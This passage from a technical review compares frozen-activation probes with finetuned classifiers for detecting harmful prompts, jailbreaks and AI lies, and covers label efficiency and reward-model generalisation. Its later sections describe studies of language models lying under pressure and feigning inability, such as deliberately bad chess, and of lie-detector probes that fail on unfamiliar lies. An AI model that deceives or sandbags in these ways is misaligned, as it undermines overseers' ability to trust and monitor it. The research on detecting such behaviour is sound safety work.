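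This is another type B comparison, although a type A comparison was possible. Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on the probabilities that a finetuned version of Sonnet 4 had assigned to the training exchanges, but they compared the probe only with the two smaller models. Training on the original yes-or-no labels worked about as well, so the finetuned model's probabilities don't explain the probe's success.

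A probe with slightly lower accuracy can still catch attacks that a finetuned classifier misses. On the attack data, the scores of the probe and Haiku 4.5 were less correlated than those of the two finetuned models, and averaging the probe's scores with Haiku 4.5's stopped more attacks than either did alone. *Activation Monitoring* likewise describes probes whose errors were uncorrelated with those of text classifiers of similar accuracy. The different backbones may explain some of the lower correlation, since Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 could score a prompt differently even if both were finetuned.

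### Probes against ready-made guard models

*Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) provides a type C comparison. The researchers trained a small neural network on the last-token activation of a frozen Llama-3.1-8B, using each benchmark's own training set, and measured performance by F1.

On AEGIS 2.0, a set of labeled conversations with language models, their probe scored 83.5. WildGuard, a guard with seven billion parameters, scored 81.9, and Llama Guard 3 scored 77.3. On BeaverTails, another collection, the probe got 82.7 and WildGuard 84.4. The best score there, 89.9, belongs to BeaverDam, a guard that the creators of BeaverTails trained on their own data. The probe therefore lost by seven points to the guard that had learned from the same dataset. (Khatri and colleagues took the guards' scores from other papers, so small differences may not mean much.)

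*A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026) also compares probes with a finetuned model, WildGuard, trained on the same data: WildGuardMix, a mixture of ordinary and adversarial prompts. WildGuard has seven billion parameters, while the probes read a frozen Llama-3.2-3B. This is a type B comparison in which the finetuned side has the larger backbone. The scores are again F1.

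| Classifier | WildGuardMix (ID) | ToxicChat (OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen 3B, simple pooling and a linear head | 82.8 | 53.3 |
| Frozen 3B, learned weights for tokens and layers | 86.0 | 64.8 |
| Frozen 3B, multi-head attention | 88.6 | 72.9 |
| WildGuard, finetuned 7B | 88.9 | 70.8 |

The attention-based readout, with 35 million trained parameters, scored slightly below WildGuard on ID data and slightly above it on OOD data. The distortion theory predicts this order. The frozen model had fewer than half as many parameters as WildGuard. But the margins are small, and Meyoyan and Del Corro treat the comparison as indicative only. They tried about 100 probe configurations per dataset and took WildGuard's OOD score from its original paper.

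The simplest probe, by contrast, lost 29 points when the test data changed, while WildGuard lost 18. All three readouts used the same frozen backbone, so freezing doesn't protect a classifier against unfamiliar data if the readout relies on the wrong parts of the features.

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) compares a wider set of detectors. A very simple probe, refitted to each protected model with ten pairs of examples, had an AUROC between 0.948 and 0.962. Ready-made guards scored 0.908 (Qwen3Guard), 0.875 (WildGuard) and 0.749 (the one-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3). SIREN, a ready-made probe with 14 million parameters, came last with 0.697. The detectors fitted to the task did best, and the ready-made ones varied widely whether they were probes or finetuned guards.

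### How much of the advantage comes from freezing?

In these harm-detection studies, little or none of the advantage comes from freezing. The larger backbone accounts for most of it in type B comparisons, and better-matched labels probably account for most of it in type C. The high-stakes results allow a rough calculation. Write $P$ for a probe's AUROC and $F$ for a finetuned model's, with the backbone's size in billions of parameters as a subscript. Then

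$$P_{70} - F_8 = (P_{70} - P_8) + (P_8 - F_8).$$

Moving the probe from the 8-billion-parameter model to the 70-billion-parameter one raised the score by $P_{70} - P_8 = 0.916 - 0.887 = 0.029$. Probing the smaller model instead of finetuning it changed the score by $P_8 - F_8$. Since $F_8$ was somewhat above 0.916, this lowered the score by more than 0.029. The two effects roughly cancel, so a probe on a 70-billion-parameter model looks comparable to a finetuned model about a ninth of its size. A probe on Gemma-3-27B reached 0.913, so most of the gain from size had already appeared at 27 billion parameters.

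In the bioweapon study, probing lost more detection performance relative to full finetuning. Using a probe on the largest model instead of finetuning it fully lowered performance as much as switching to a finetuned model that takes 11 to 50 times less compute to run. The large backbone offset enough of this loss that the better probes still beat the two smallest finetuned models.

A larger model can do better on OOD data even without a probe. Alderete and colleagues compared their finetuned 400-million-parameter models with Ministral 3 8B, which they only prompted. The best finetuned model scored about six points higher than the 8B model on ID prompts. On WildJailbreak, the 8B model was 73% to 78% accurate, while the finetuned models were 55% to 70% accurate. The finetuned models also flagged 27% to 66% of benign OR-Bench prompts, compared with 2% to 3% for the 8B model. The 8B model differs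 in instruction training as well as size, so size may not explain the whole gap. Either way, a probe on such a model could beat a small finetuned classifier on OOD data even if freezing the model gave no benefit.

Even $P_8 - F_8$ doesn't isolate the effect of freezing, because a linear probe also has a much simpler readout than a finetuned network. When Meyoyan and Del Corro trained and tested on ToxicChat, replacing simple pooling with multi-head attention raised F1 on the same frozen backbone from 73.5 to 84.5. In Jiao and Anderson's work on agents, richer readouts of frozen features closed most or all of the gap to full finetuning. Together with the bioweapon classifier in which only one layer was retrained, these results suggest that freezing features sacrifices little accuracy if the readout is good enough. They don't show that freezing improves accuracy. The best evidence for that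 is the chemical-weapons result, but its tuning is uncertain.

A finetuned model can also learn from more than labels. Alderete and colleagues used LoRA to train a small model to write a one-sentence reason after its verdict, using reasons written by the 8B model. Accuracy on WildJailbreak rose from 56% to 69%, and the share of benign OR-Bench prompts that it flagged fell from 66% to 29%. In in-distribution tests, a meaningless sentence of the same length did not help, so the content of the reasons seems to matter. A linear probe that outputs a single score cannot learn directly from such text. Comparisons that give both methods only yes-or-no labels may therefore understate how well finetuning can work on unfamiliar prompts.

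## How many labelled examples does each method need?

Most of the comparisons in which finetuning detected harm better used thousands of labels, but a developer who has just discovered a new kind of attack may have only thirty. In experiments, a plain linear probe doesn't reliably beat finetuning even with only 64 labels, although in theory it should do relatively well with so few. Describing the task to the model in words often improves results more than freezing its weights does.

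### Why a probe should need fewer labels

A probe has thousands of adjustable parameters where finetuning has billions, and its training problem has only one solution. With labels $y_i$ written as $+1$ or $-1$ and the constant $b$ left out, penalized logistic regression minimizes

$$J(w) = \sum_i \log\left(1+e^{-y_i\, w\cdot h_i}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2.$$

Its matrix of second derivatives is

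$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,h_i h_i^\top + \lambda I,$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability of harm. The sum has no negative eigenvalues and the penalty adds $\lambda$ to each, so $J$ is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. The penalty is essential when labels are few, because the unpenalized loss has no lowest point if a flat boundary can separate all the training prompts.

Refitting a probe to the same labelled examples gives the same probe, although a different sample of 32 prompts would give a different one. Attention probes, which also learn how to weight the tokens, may not give the same result when refitted. Finetuning on the same examples can produce different models depending on the random seed. Alderete and colleagues cite earlier work on BERT-Large, an older language model, in which changing only the seed gave scores on small datasets a standard deviation of 6 to 10 points.

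Learning theory has a standard bound for a linear classifier on $k$ fixed features. Suppose $n$ labeled prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, and $\hat w$ is the linear classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on them. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{err}(\hat w) \;\le\; \min_w \text{err}(w) + C\sqrt{\frac{k+\log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\text{err}$ is the share of test prompts misclassified and $C$ is a constant. (Logistic regression minimizes a smoother loss, which has similar bounds.) The square root is the cost of having a limited sample, and halving it takes four times as many labels. The minimum is the error of the best possible linear classifier on these features. If the backbone doesn't represent something the task needs, or represents it only nonlinearly, the minimum stays high no matter how many labels the developer collects. Finetuning can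 lower it by changing the features. The bound also leaves out any shift between training and test data.

Counting parameters greatly overstates how many labels are needed. When $k = 8192$ and $n = 32$, the value of $\sqrt{k/n}$ is 16, which is useless as a bound on an error rate because error rates can't exceed 1. A different bound depends on how widely the features separate the classes. If every activation has length at most $R$, and every prompt is on the correct side of a flat boundary and at least $\gamma$ away from it, the number of labels needed grows with $(R/\gamma)^2$, regardless of the number of coordinates. Good pretrained features can separate the classes widely and so need few labels. For similar reasons, finetuning a model with billions of weights doesn't require billions of labels.

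A simplified calculation shows why the crossing point between the two methods can vary so much. Suppose a probe's error is $0.10 + 0.4/\sqrt n$ and finetuning's is $0.06 + 0.8/\sqrt n$. The probe is better up to

$$n = \left(\frac{0.8-0.4}{0.10-0.06}\right)^2 = 100$$

labels. If better features lowered the probe's floor from 0.10 to 0.08, the crossing point would move to 400. Halving the gap between the floors quadruples the number of labels at which finetuning overtakes the probe.

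### Where the curves cross

Kornblith and colleagues (2019) found that on image classification, probing was ahead only below roughly 30 examples per class. A recent test on text used 16 per class. Uddin, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?*, built a classifier on frozen features of RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model trained to fill in blanks. It works as follows:

1. Place the text in eight short templates that each contain a blank, such as the text followed by "It was" and a blank. Keep the plain text as a ninth version.
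2. Read two vectors per layer from the top 12 layers for each version, which gives 216 vectors.
3. Fit 113 candidate classifiers with methods that have an exact solution, such as linear discriminant analysis. Some also use the model's own scores for words that could fill the blank and stand for the classes.
4. Choose the best candidate, or average several, by their accuracy on labeled examples held out from fitting.

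The second-to-last step uses 16 templates for the word scores, so the model processes each text a total of 17 times. Claude, a language model, wrote the templates and the program. The table shows average accuracy with 16 labelled examples per class for training and another 16 per class for choosing settings.

| Method | 11 development datasets | 6 held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-form classifier on frozen features | 90.0 | 63.8 |
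| Full finetuning | 84.7 | 61.4 |
| LoRA | 86.2 | 61.3 |
| Prompt-based finetuning | 90.5 | 65.2 |

The development datasets, mostly about sentiment and topics, shaped the method, and test results influenced some design decisions, so the six held-out datasets are a cleaner check. On those, the frozen classifier led full finetuning by about two points, but six datasets are too few to establish a lead that small. On CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, full finetuning and LoRA beat the frozen classifier by 5 to 9 points.

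Prompt-based finetuning scored highest on both groups even though it changes every weight. Unlike ordinary finetuning, it predicts a word for the blank, so it starts from the pretrained output layer instead of a random head. The poor results of ordinary finetuning therefore seem to come mainly from the new head and only a little, if at all, from changing the weights. The frozen classifier even had an advantage, because it used 17 versions of each text and prompt-based finetuning used one. In an earlier study that Alderete and colleagues cite, finetuning with a fill-in-the-blank question also beat finetuning with a new head when examples were few, and the benefit shrank as data grew.

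The closed-form classifier is also far more elaborate than a standard probe. Uddin and colleagues included two linear probes on the last layer, one of them using a single template. These are the averages on the development datasets:

| Training labels | Linear probe | Linear probe with template | Closed-form classifier | Full finetuning | Prompt-based finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 77.3 | 86.5 | 91.3 | 87.8 | 91.9 |
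| 512 | 87.2 | 90.1 | 93.8 | 93.2 | 93.9 |
| 8,192 | 91.3 | 92.5 | 95.0 | 94.7 | 95.1 |

Finetuning beat both linear probes at every training set size. Its lead over the plain probe was largest with the fewest labels, the opposite of what the simple theory predicts. The lead was 10.5 points with 64 labelled examples and 3.3 points with 8,192.

Part of the reason may be that each method also had about 1,000 labeled examples for choosing settings. Finetuning used them to set its learning rate and stopping point, so it needed more than 64 labels. RoBERTa's last layer is also a poor input for a probe. When Uddin and colleagues used 12 layers and 16 templates with a logistic probe, it came within a point of full finetuning on the development datasets but was 2.1 to 2.8 points behind on the held-out ones.

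Finetuning was less reliable. Full finetuning collapsed into predicting a single class in 4 of 264 runs, and LoRA did so in 20 of 264. Prompt-based finetuning never did. With 64 labels, the accuracy of full finetuning and LoRA had a standard deviation of up to 12 points across seeds on some datasets.

Freezing the model gave no advantage on unfamiliar data. Uddin and colleagues trained a slightly earlier version of their classifier on six sentiment datasets in turn, with 512 labels each, and tested it on reviews from other sources. It averaged 90.2%, compared with 91.1% for full finetuning and 90.1% for prompt-based finetuning.

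### Asking the model a question first

Adding one template raised the linear probe's accuracy by nine points at 64 labels. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, studied this effect at OpenAI on a version of GPT-4o. Their tasks were detecting harassment, violence and false answers to factual questions, and classifying the sentiment of film reviews. They compared three kinds of probe:

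- A raw probe reads the activation at the last token of the passage.
- A prompted probe reads the last token after an added question, like Anthropic's suffix probe.
- A sparse-autoencoder probe first translates each activation into a list of 512,000 features, of which only about 64 are active at a time. The translating network, the autoencoder, learns these features without labels. The probe takes each feature's maximum over the passage and uses the 1,000 features that differ most between the classes.

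The prompted probe generally needed the fewest labels, and it beat the raw probe by the most when labels were scarcest. With more labels, the sparse-autoencoder probe caught up. Given enough data, all three probes could beat the model's own yes-or-no answer, most clearly on false answers.

Tillman and Mossing think the question makes the model gather the relevant information at the last token. Under the theory, this would widen the gap between the classes, so a probe would need fewer examples to find a good boundary. The autoencoder also reduces the number of labels needed, but it required billions of tokens of unlabeled text. In two of four tests with a shift in language or format, its probe performed worse out of distribution than a raw probe with the same in-distribution performance. The prompted probe matched or beat the raw probe in all four.

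Prompting reduces the compute a probe saves, because the model has to process the passage again along with the question. If the question comes after the passage, though, the model can process the passage once and reuse the result for many questions.

Tillman and Mossing found that labeled examples were more useful for training a probe than for prompting. When they put up to 32 labeled examples in the prompt, the model's own answers didn't improve, and on the moderation tasks they tended to get worse. They didn't systematically compare their methods with finetuning, and mention only that a much smaller finetuned moderation model, trained on a different and larger dataset, matched or slightly exceeded their best methods on harassment and violence.

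### Few labels for safety tasks

McKenzie and colleagues compared probes with finetuning on synthetic high-stakes conversations, varying the number of labels. Their probes on Llama-3.3-70B needed about as many labels as a finetuned one-billion-parameter Llama, and fewer than a finetuned 8-billion-parameter one. This is a type B comparison, so the larger backbone may account for the probes' efficiency. Among the probes, the mean-pooled one did best on small training sets, while the attention probe and a similar softmax probe needed more data before they outperformed it.

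Finetuning can also work with very few labels if it changes few parameters. In *Data-Efficient Adaptation of LLMs via Attention Head Reweighting*, Oikarinen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a single multiplier for each attention head, a unit that moves information between tokens. They compared this method with LoRA on four models, and the table shows average accuracy.

| Method | Trained parameters | Jailbreaks, 10 labels | Jailbreaks, 100 labels | Toxic comments, 10 labels | Toxic comments, 100 labels |
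|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head multipliers | 512 to 1,200 | 79.7 | 92.8 | 72.8 | 74.7 |
| LoRA | 106,000 to 479,000 | 69.6 | 94.3 | 56.9 | 75.9 |

The smaller method did much better with 10 labels and slightly worse with 100. Theory predicts this crossover between a probe and finetuning, but both methods here change the features. The number of trained parameters may therefore explain much of the effect that people attribute to freezing the features. Oikarinen and colleagues also tried full finetuning on some datasets, and it did considerably worse than LoRA and similar methods.

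Describing the task in the prompt helped here as well. The prompts also named the classes, and each training input contained ten labeled examples. Including these examples raised accuracy by about ten points on the two datasets where Oikarinen and colleagues tested it. When the training inputs lacked them, no finetuning method beat showing the examples to the original model.

A few labels also go further if the classifier already knows related rules. Balashankar, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Few-shot Generalization of Safety Classifiers via Data Augmented Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, started with a 62-billion-parameter model already finetuned on four kinds of toxic comment. They then gave it five examples of a fifth kind. Averaged over the five possible choices of new kind, the AUROC was:

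- 0.73 before any further training
- 0.72 after full finetuning on the five examples
- 0.79 after LoRA
- 0.77 after prompt tuning, which keeps the weights fixed and trains about 50,000 numbers that act as extra input

Adding the 100 most similar examples from the old kinds raised full finetuning to about 0.82 and prompt tuning to about 0.89. On a second task, judging whether actions are morally acceptable, prompt tuning barely improved when the added old examples were chosen at random. So the similarity of the added examples mattered as well as their number.

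The two studies show that a handful of labels can be enough for finetuning. Neither includes a linear probe, so they don't establish that finetuning would beat one.

### When more labels stop helping

Cunningham and colleagues trained Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 probe on about a quarter of their conversation data and found that using more did not help. The bound predicts this once sampling error is small compared with the error of the best linear classifier.

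Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured that floor directly. They trained probes on 20 base models with 32 to a million labels, using six datasets of closely matched pairs. One harmful request, for example, asks which printer turns out passable twenty pound notes, and its harmless twin replaces "twenty pound" with "stage money". They define the probe's error $E$ as one minus its AUROC. For judging whether statements are true, the errors on seven Qwen2.5 models roughly follow

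$$E(N,D) = E(N) + \big(0.5 - E(N)\big)\frac{3400}{3400 + D\sqrt N}, \qquad E(N) = 0.15\,N^{-0.22},$$

where $N$ is the model's size in billions of parameters and $D$ is the number of labels. With no labels the error is 0.5, which is chance, and with unlimited labels it falls to the floor $E(N)$. The formula gives these errors:

| Backbone | 1,000 labels | 10,000 labels | 100,000 labels | Unlimited labels |
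|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 72 billion parameters | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

A probe on the large model does about as well with 1,000 labels as one on the small model does with 100,000. The formula is off by 0.03 on average, and fitting each model separately gives an even larger difference in how quickly the probes improve with more labels. The probe on the smallest model needed 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its floor, while the probe on the largest needed 240.

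The floor depends on the readout as well as the backbone. The probe in the formula reads every layer at every token, like the one on Claude Sonnet 4. Wu and Wei compared it with a probe that reads one layer at the last token. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the one-layer probe was better until there were about 9,100 labels, after which the every-layer probe was better. Which of two frozen-feature probes is better can therefore depend on the number of labels, just as it can for a probe and a finetuned model. Wu and Wei did not finetune any models, so we can't tell from their floors how much finetuning would gain.

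These label counts are high partly because matched pairs are hard to tell apart. On many public safety datasets, probes come close to their best performance with few labels. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) found that probes needed far fewer labelled examples when the data was unmatched or less tightly matched. Checkervarty trained the probes on activations from one layer of Gemma-3-27B, using 10 to 590 synthetic conversations, and considered a learning curve flat once no further doubling of the data raised AUROC by more than 0.01.

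| What the probe detects | Examples until the curve is flat | Median examples for half the gain |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 110 to 170 | 22 |
| Harmful replies | 110 to 350 for three of four data generators | 22 |
| Replies that follow the user's instruction | 350 or more | 164 |

The instruction task needed more data because it covers several unrelated ways to fail, such as refusing without reason or contradicting a supplied document. For any one kind of conversation, about 7 to 11 examples of that kind were enough for half the gain on all three tasks. But training on one kind and testing on the others gave an AUROC of 0.98 for high-stakes conversations, 0.86 for harmful replies and 0.80 for instructions. A developer of a harm detector should therefore probably label examples of new kinds of harm before labelling more of a familiar kind.

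A flat curve can also mean that the labelled examples are the wrong kind. When the generator had only the general definition of the instruction task, the probe averaged 0.71 after 590 synthetic examples. The same type of probe reached 0.98 when Checkervarty trained it on real examples from the test sources. The backbone's features were good enough, and more synthetic examples of the same kind would not have closed the gap.

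This helps explain why a few examples from deployment can be so valuable. McKenzie and colleagues took a probe trained on synthetic conversations and continued training it on real ones from each test source, half of them high-stakes. Just 32 real examples improved the probe, and with more it overtook the prompted Llama-3.3-70B, which had beaten the probe trained only on synthetic data. Starting from synthetic data helped even with 256 real examples. They didn't train the finetuned models on any of these examples, so it isn't clear whether the examples improve a probe more than a finetuned model.

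Real harmful examples are usually much scarcer than benign ones. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) compared training probes on all the available negatives with balanced training, which uses only as many negatives as positives. With 1 to 10 spam emails as positives, using 1,750 normal emails raised the average AUROC of the best probes by 0.045 over balanced training. At a 1% false positive rate, the probes also caught 9 percentage points more spam. The AUROC advantage disappeared with 50 to 150 positives.

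Tyagi and Heimersheim created synthetic positives by having a language model write variations on the few real spam emails. Doubling the number of positives this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but multiplying it by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, probably because the probes began to learn the style of the generated emails. For images, *SafetyPairs* (Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues, 2025) edited each unsafe picture to remove only what made it unsafe. Adding these safe versions improved linear probes trained on 2 to 32 images per class, since they share the background and style that a probe might otherwise mistake for signs of harm.

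## Do probes generalise better on other judgements, such as lies and preferences?

Few studies of harm detection train a probe and a finetuned model on the same backbone and test both on unfamiliar data. Researchers have run more of these comparisons on other judgements, such as which of two answers is better or whether a model is lying, and probes don't reliably generalise better than finetuned models. Probes have a small average lead in the broadest comparison, but it comes mostly from one test, and they do worse than finetuned models in the comparison with the most labels.

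### Sixty-nine shifts for reward models

A reward model scores answers to an instruction, and developers use the scores to train chatbots. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, trained reward models on about 650 examples each. Every example paired an answer that followed the instruction with one that didn't. They then tested each model on pairs of a different kind.

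Most of the 69 shifts change the subject, format or difficulty, for example from programming to US history. The others check whether the model learned something other than following instructions. In one, the better answer is always the shorter one in training and the longer one in the test. In another, the test instructions offer a reward, such as $100, for disobeying them.

The comparison is type A, on LLaMA-30B. For LoRA, Clymer and colleagues replaced the output layer with a new random head, which should make feature distortion worse. The most successful method on frozen features was mass mean shift:

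1. Read the output of every attention head at the last token of each training answer.
2. For each attention head, subtract the average output for bad answers from the average for good ones. This gives a direction.
3. Keep the 48 attention heads that best classify the training examples.
4. For a new pair, subtract one answer's activations from the other's, and choose between them by how well the difference lines up with the 48 directions.

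The score, differential elicitation, is

$$\frac{S - Z}{T},$$

where $S$ is the accuracy on the new kind of pair. $Z$ is the accuracy of the untrained model when it picks whichever answer it finds more probable, and $T$ is the best accuracy that any method reached by training on the new kind directly. A score of zero therefore means that training added nothing.

The table gives averages for the 15 hardest shifts, which make up the GENIES benchmark. A perfect method would score about 48%.

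| Method | ID accuracy | Differential elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Mass mean shift (frozen) | 86% | 12% |
| Similar method on whole layers (frozen) | 84% | 9% |
| The same, with a different prompt | 80% | 4% |
| LoRA | 94% | 4% |
| Prompt tuning (weights fixed) | 84% | -1% |
| Random choice | 50% | -1% |

LoRA did best on in-distribution data and worse than mass mean shift on out-of-distribution data, as the distortion theory predicts. But Clymer and colleagues chose these 15 shifts partly because standard finetuning did badly on them, which biases the comparison against LoRA. They also took LoRA's learning rate from an earlier paper instead of tuning it. Changing the prompt lowered one frozen method's score by five points, to LoRA's level.

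The scores for individual shifts make the frozen method's lead look weaker still. LoRA beat mass mean shift on eight of the 15. Most of the average lead comes from the test with short and long answers, where mass mean shift scored 63% and LoRA 0%. Without that test, the lead shrinks from 6.5 points to 2.5. (These averages come from the scores for each shift, which run slightly higher than the headline figures.)

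Random choice scored 52% on the same test, which makes even that win less impressive. Judging by the scores, LoRA picked the shorter answer almost every time, while mass mean shift was right about 60% of the time. LoRA still tended to pick the shorter answer when 10% of its training examples had a longer correct answer.

On three shifts, none of the five trained methods with published scores beat random choice by more than two points:

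- Training used bad answers paired with even worse ones, and the test used better answers.
- The test instructions asked for a wrong answer. LoRA and mass mean shift both fell far below chance, because they kept choosing the right one.
- The test instructions offered a reward for disobeying.

Across all 69 shifts, the LoRA-finetuned model chose the answer that followed the instruction 66% of the time, slightly less often than it chose the answer the original model rated more probable (70%).

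### From easy questions to hard ones

Changes in difficulty harm generalisation less. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) compared three ways of adapting Llama-2-70b to answer questions. They trained a linear probe and QLoRA, a memory-saving version of LoRA, on 160 examples each. For the third method, in-context learning, they put eight or ten examples in the prompt without training.

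They measured how much of the gain from training on hard questions a model also gets from training on easy ones. If a model answers 60% of hard questions correctly without examples, 70% after training on hard questions and 68% after training on easy ones, training on easy questions has recovered 80% of the gain. With in-context learning, Llama-2-70b recovered between 70% and 100% on the main measures of difficulty. QLoRA's recovery was also in that range on three of the four datasets.

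Hase and colleagues give the accuracy of each method when both the training and test questions cover all difficulties:

| Questions | No examples | Linear probe | QLoRA | In-context learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC) | 85.9 | 89.5 | 89.5 | 91.8 |
| High school and college science (MMLU) | 48.3 | 53.0 | 52.8 | 56.8 |
| General knowledge (StrategyQA) | 62.4 | 68.8 | 66.4 | 70.0 |

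In the easy-to-hard results, the probe and QLoRA are nearly equal, and in-context learning beats both. Hase and colleagues describe in-context learning and QLoRA as the two most effective methods, so the probe evidently had no special advantage on hard questions. On the GENIES benchmark's two shifts from easy to hard tasks, LoRA beat mass mean shift by two and three points.

Hase and colleagues think a few easy examples are enough to draw out knowledge the model already has. It may also help that the format and the meaning of "correct" are the same for easy and hard questions, so what a method learns from the easy ones still applies to the hard ones.

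Examples help less when they are much easier than the test questions. On college science questions, in-context learning recovered 74% of the benefit with eighth-grade examples but only 57% with third-grade ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted the questions in six benchmarks into ten difficulty levels, based on how well models answer them, and found that generalisation worsens significantly as the gap between training and test difficulty grows, whether the training questions are easier or harder than the test questions.

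### Lie detectors that recognise only familiar lies

The clearest recent failure of finetuning is in lie detection. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, published by Anthropic in August 2026, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models. They first asked a model a question neutrally, then asked it again under pressure, for instance by telling the model to protect a company's reputation. If the answers conflicted, GPT-5 checked whether the second was a lie. This check changed about a quarter of the labels, so lies are evidently hard to distinguish from mistakes.

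Hopkins and colleagues used LoRA to train Gemma-3 models to answer whether a transcript contained a lie. They trained on about 5,000 examples covering half the types of lie and tested on the other half. AUROC on the trained types rose from 0.60 to 0.95, but on new types it levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than prompting the same model without finetuning. Combining more datasets in training didn't help. Larger prompted models often did better than the finetuned ones, and Qwen3-235B reached 0.98 to 0.99 on its own lies with simple prompts.

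They offer three explanations:

- The model may have no access to the cause of its answer. In one setting, earlier examples teach it to choose whichever option has a star. It then justifies the starred answer with reasons about the subject. If the part of the model that writes the explanation has no information about the star's effect, training can't teach the model to report it.
- Some "lies" may be reflexes. A model that is unsure may simply agree with the user, without any aim to mislead. A detector trained on such cases could learn to spot agreement.
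- The context may change what the model believes. A model playing a press officer may not represent its statements as false, so the detector learns to spot the change of role.

In each case, a detector can do very well on familiar lies by learning to recognise the setting. The pattern of transfer fits this. Training on false claims of being unable to draw with text characters helped to detect deliberately bad chess, another kind of feigned inability, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. Surface similarity predicted transfer better than the researchers' categories of lies did.

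The study didn't include a probe, so it shows that finetuning failed but not whether a probe would have succeeded. It is also a weak test of feature distortion. The models answered through their pretrained output layer, which can limit distortion, but their initial AUROC of 0.60 suggests that this layer wasn't much use at the start.

Probes for lies have similar trouble generalising. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any of five basic types of true and false statement worked well on the others. But a probe trained on one unusual form of lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on those basic types, so it usually ranked true and false statements in the wrong order. A probe trained on all the domains together worked well on every dataset, so the backbone does contain a direction that covers them all, but a probe trained on one type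 may not find it.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes. Choosing the best single probe for all types of deception raised AUROC by 0.032 over the baseline, while choosing the best probe for each type with hindsight raised it by 0.108. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier linear probes on models playing characters with false beliefs and reported that role-play causes failures for probes too. These studies used different lies and different models from Hopkins and colleagues, so their scores can't show which method generalises better.

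### Preferences with few and many labels

Reward models offer a more direct comparison. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, trained two classifiers on the same 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and the same human preferences. One kept the backbone frozen and trained a small nonlinear head, so it is slightly more flexible than a linear probe. The other was finetuned. The scores are accuracy in picking the preferred answer:

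| Training pairs | Classifier | Unified-Feedback (ID) | HHH-Alignment (OOD) | MT-Bench (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Finetuned | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Finetuned | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Finetuned | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |

With 8,000 pairs, the frozen classifier did worse than finetuning on ID data but better on one OOD test, HHH-Alignment, as the distortion theory predicts. That test contains only a couple of hundred comparisons, though, so the 3.7-point lead could be chance. With 40,000 pairs or more, finetuning did better on every test. The frozen classifier barely improved with fifty times as many labels, probably because the small backbone's features weren't good enough for the task.

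Yang and colleagues' third approach, based on the work of Kumar and colleagues, was to finetune the backbone but keep its original output layer and train it to continue predicting the text of the preferred answers. This keeps the features from drifting too far from those needed for text prediction. With 40,000 pairs, it scored 78.7 on HHH-Alignment, over eight points higher than ordinary finetuning, and also gained 2.7 points on ID data. Less distortion could explain the OOD gain, while the ID gain suggests that the extra task also reduces ordinary overfitting.

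Probes did better in Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*. The tasks were judging the quality of texts and answering common-sense questions. Each pair of options appeared in two prompts, one ending with "Choice 1" as the answer and the other with "Choice 2". The probe's input was the difference between the two activations, which removes most of what the prompts share.

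With 5,000 labels, these probes beat both LoRA and full finetuning on Gemma 2 models of three sizes. This is a type A win, but on in-distribution data. On text quality, the finetuned models did worse than even a probe fitted without labels. Maiya and colleagues think finetuning needs many more labels for such subjective judgements, and expect it to overtake the probe eventually.

### Distorted features or surface cues?

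*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that finetuning pulls a model's features towards its training data. The paper studies weak-to-strong training, in which a small model supplies the labels for a larger one, to imitate people supervising a system more capable than themselves. A 1-billion-parameter Llama learned from true preference labels and then labelled new pairs. An 8-billion-parameter Llama was then finetuned on those labels with LoRA.

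The training loss included an anchoring penalty to limit changes in the features. For each token of an answer, the penalty measures the squared distance between the student's final-layer activation and that of a frozen copy of the original model. The table shows accuracy after training on HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences about helpfulness.

| Student's training | HelpSteer3 (ID) | Anthropic Helpful (OOD) | UltraFeedback (OOD) |
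|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labels | 75.7 | 54.4 | 68.7 |
| Weak labels, strong anchoring | 76.6 | 58.2 | 70.2 |
| Weak labels, light anchoring | 77.6 | 61.2 | 71.8 |
| True labels | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |

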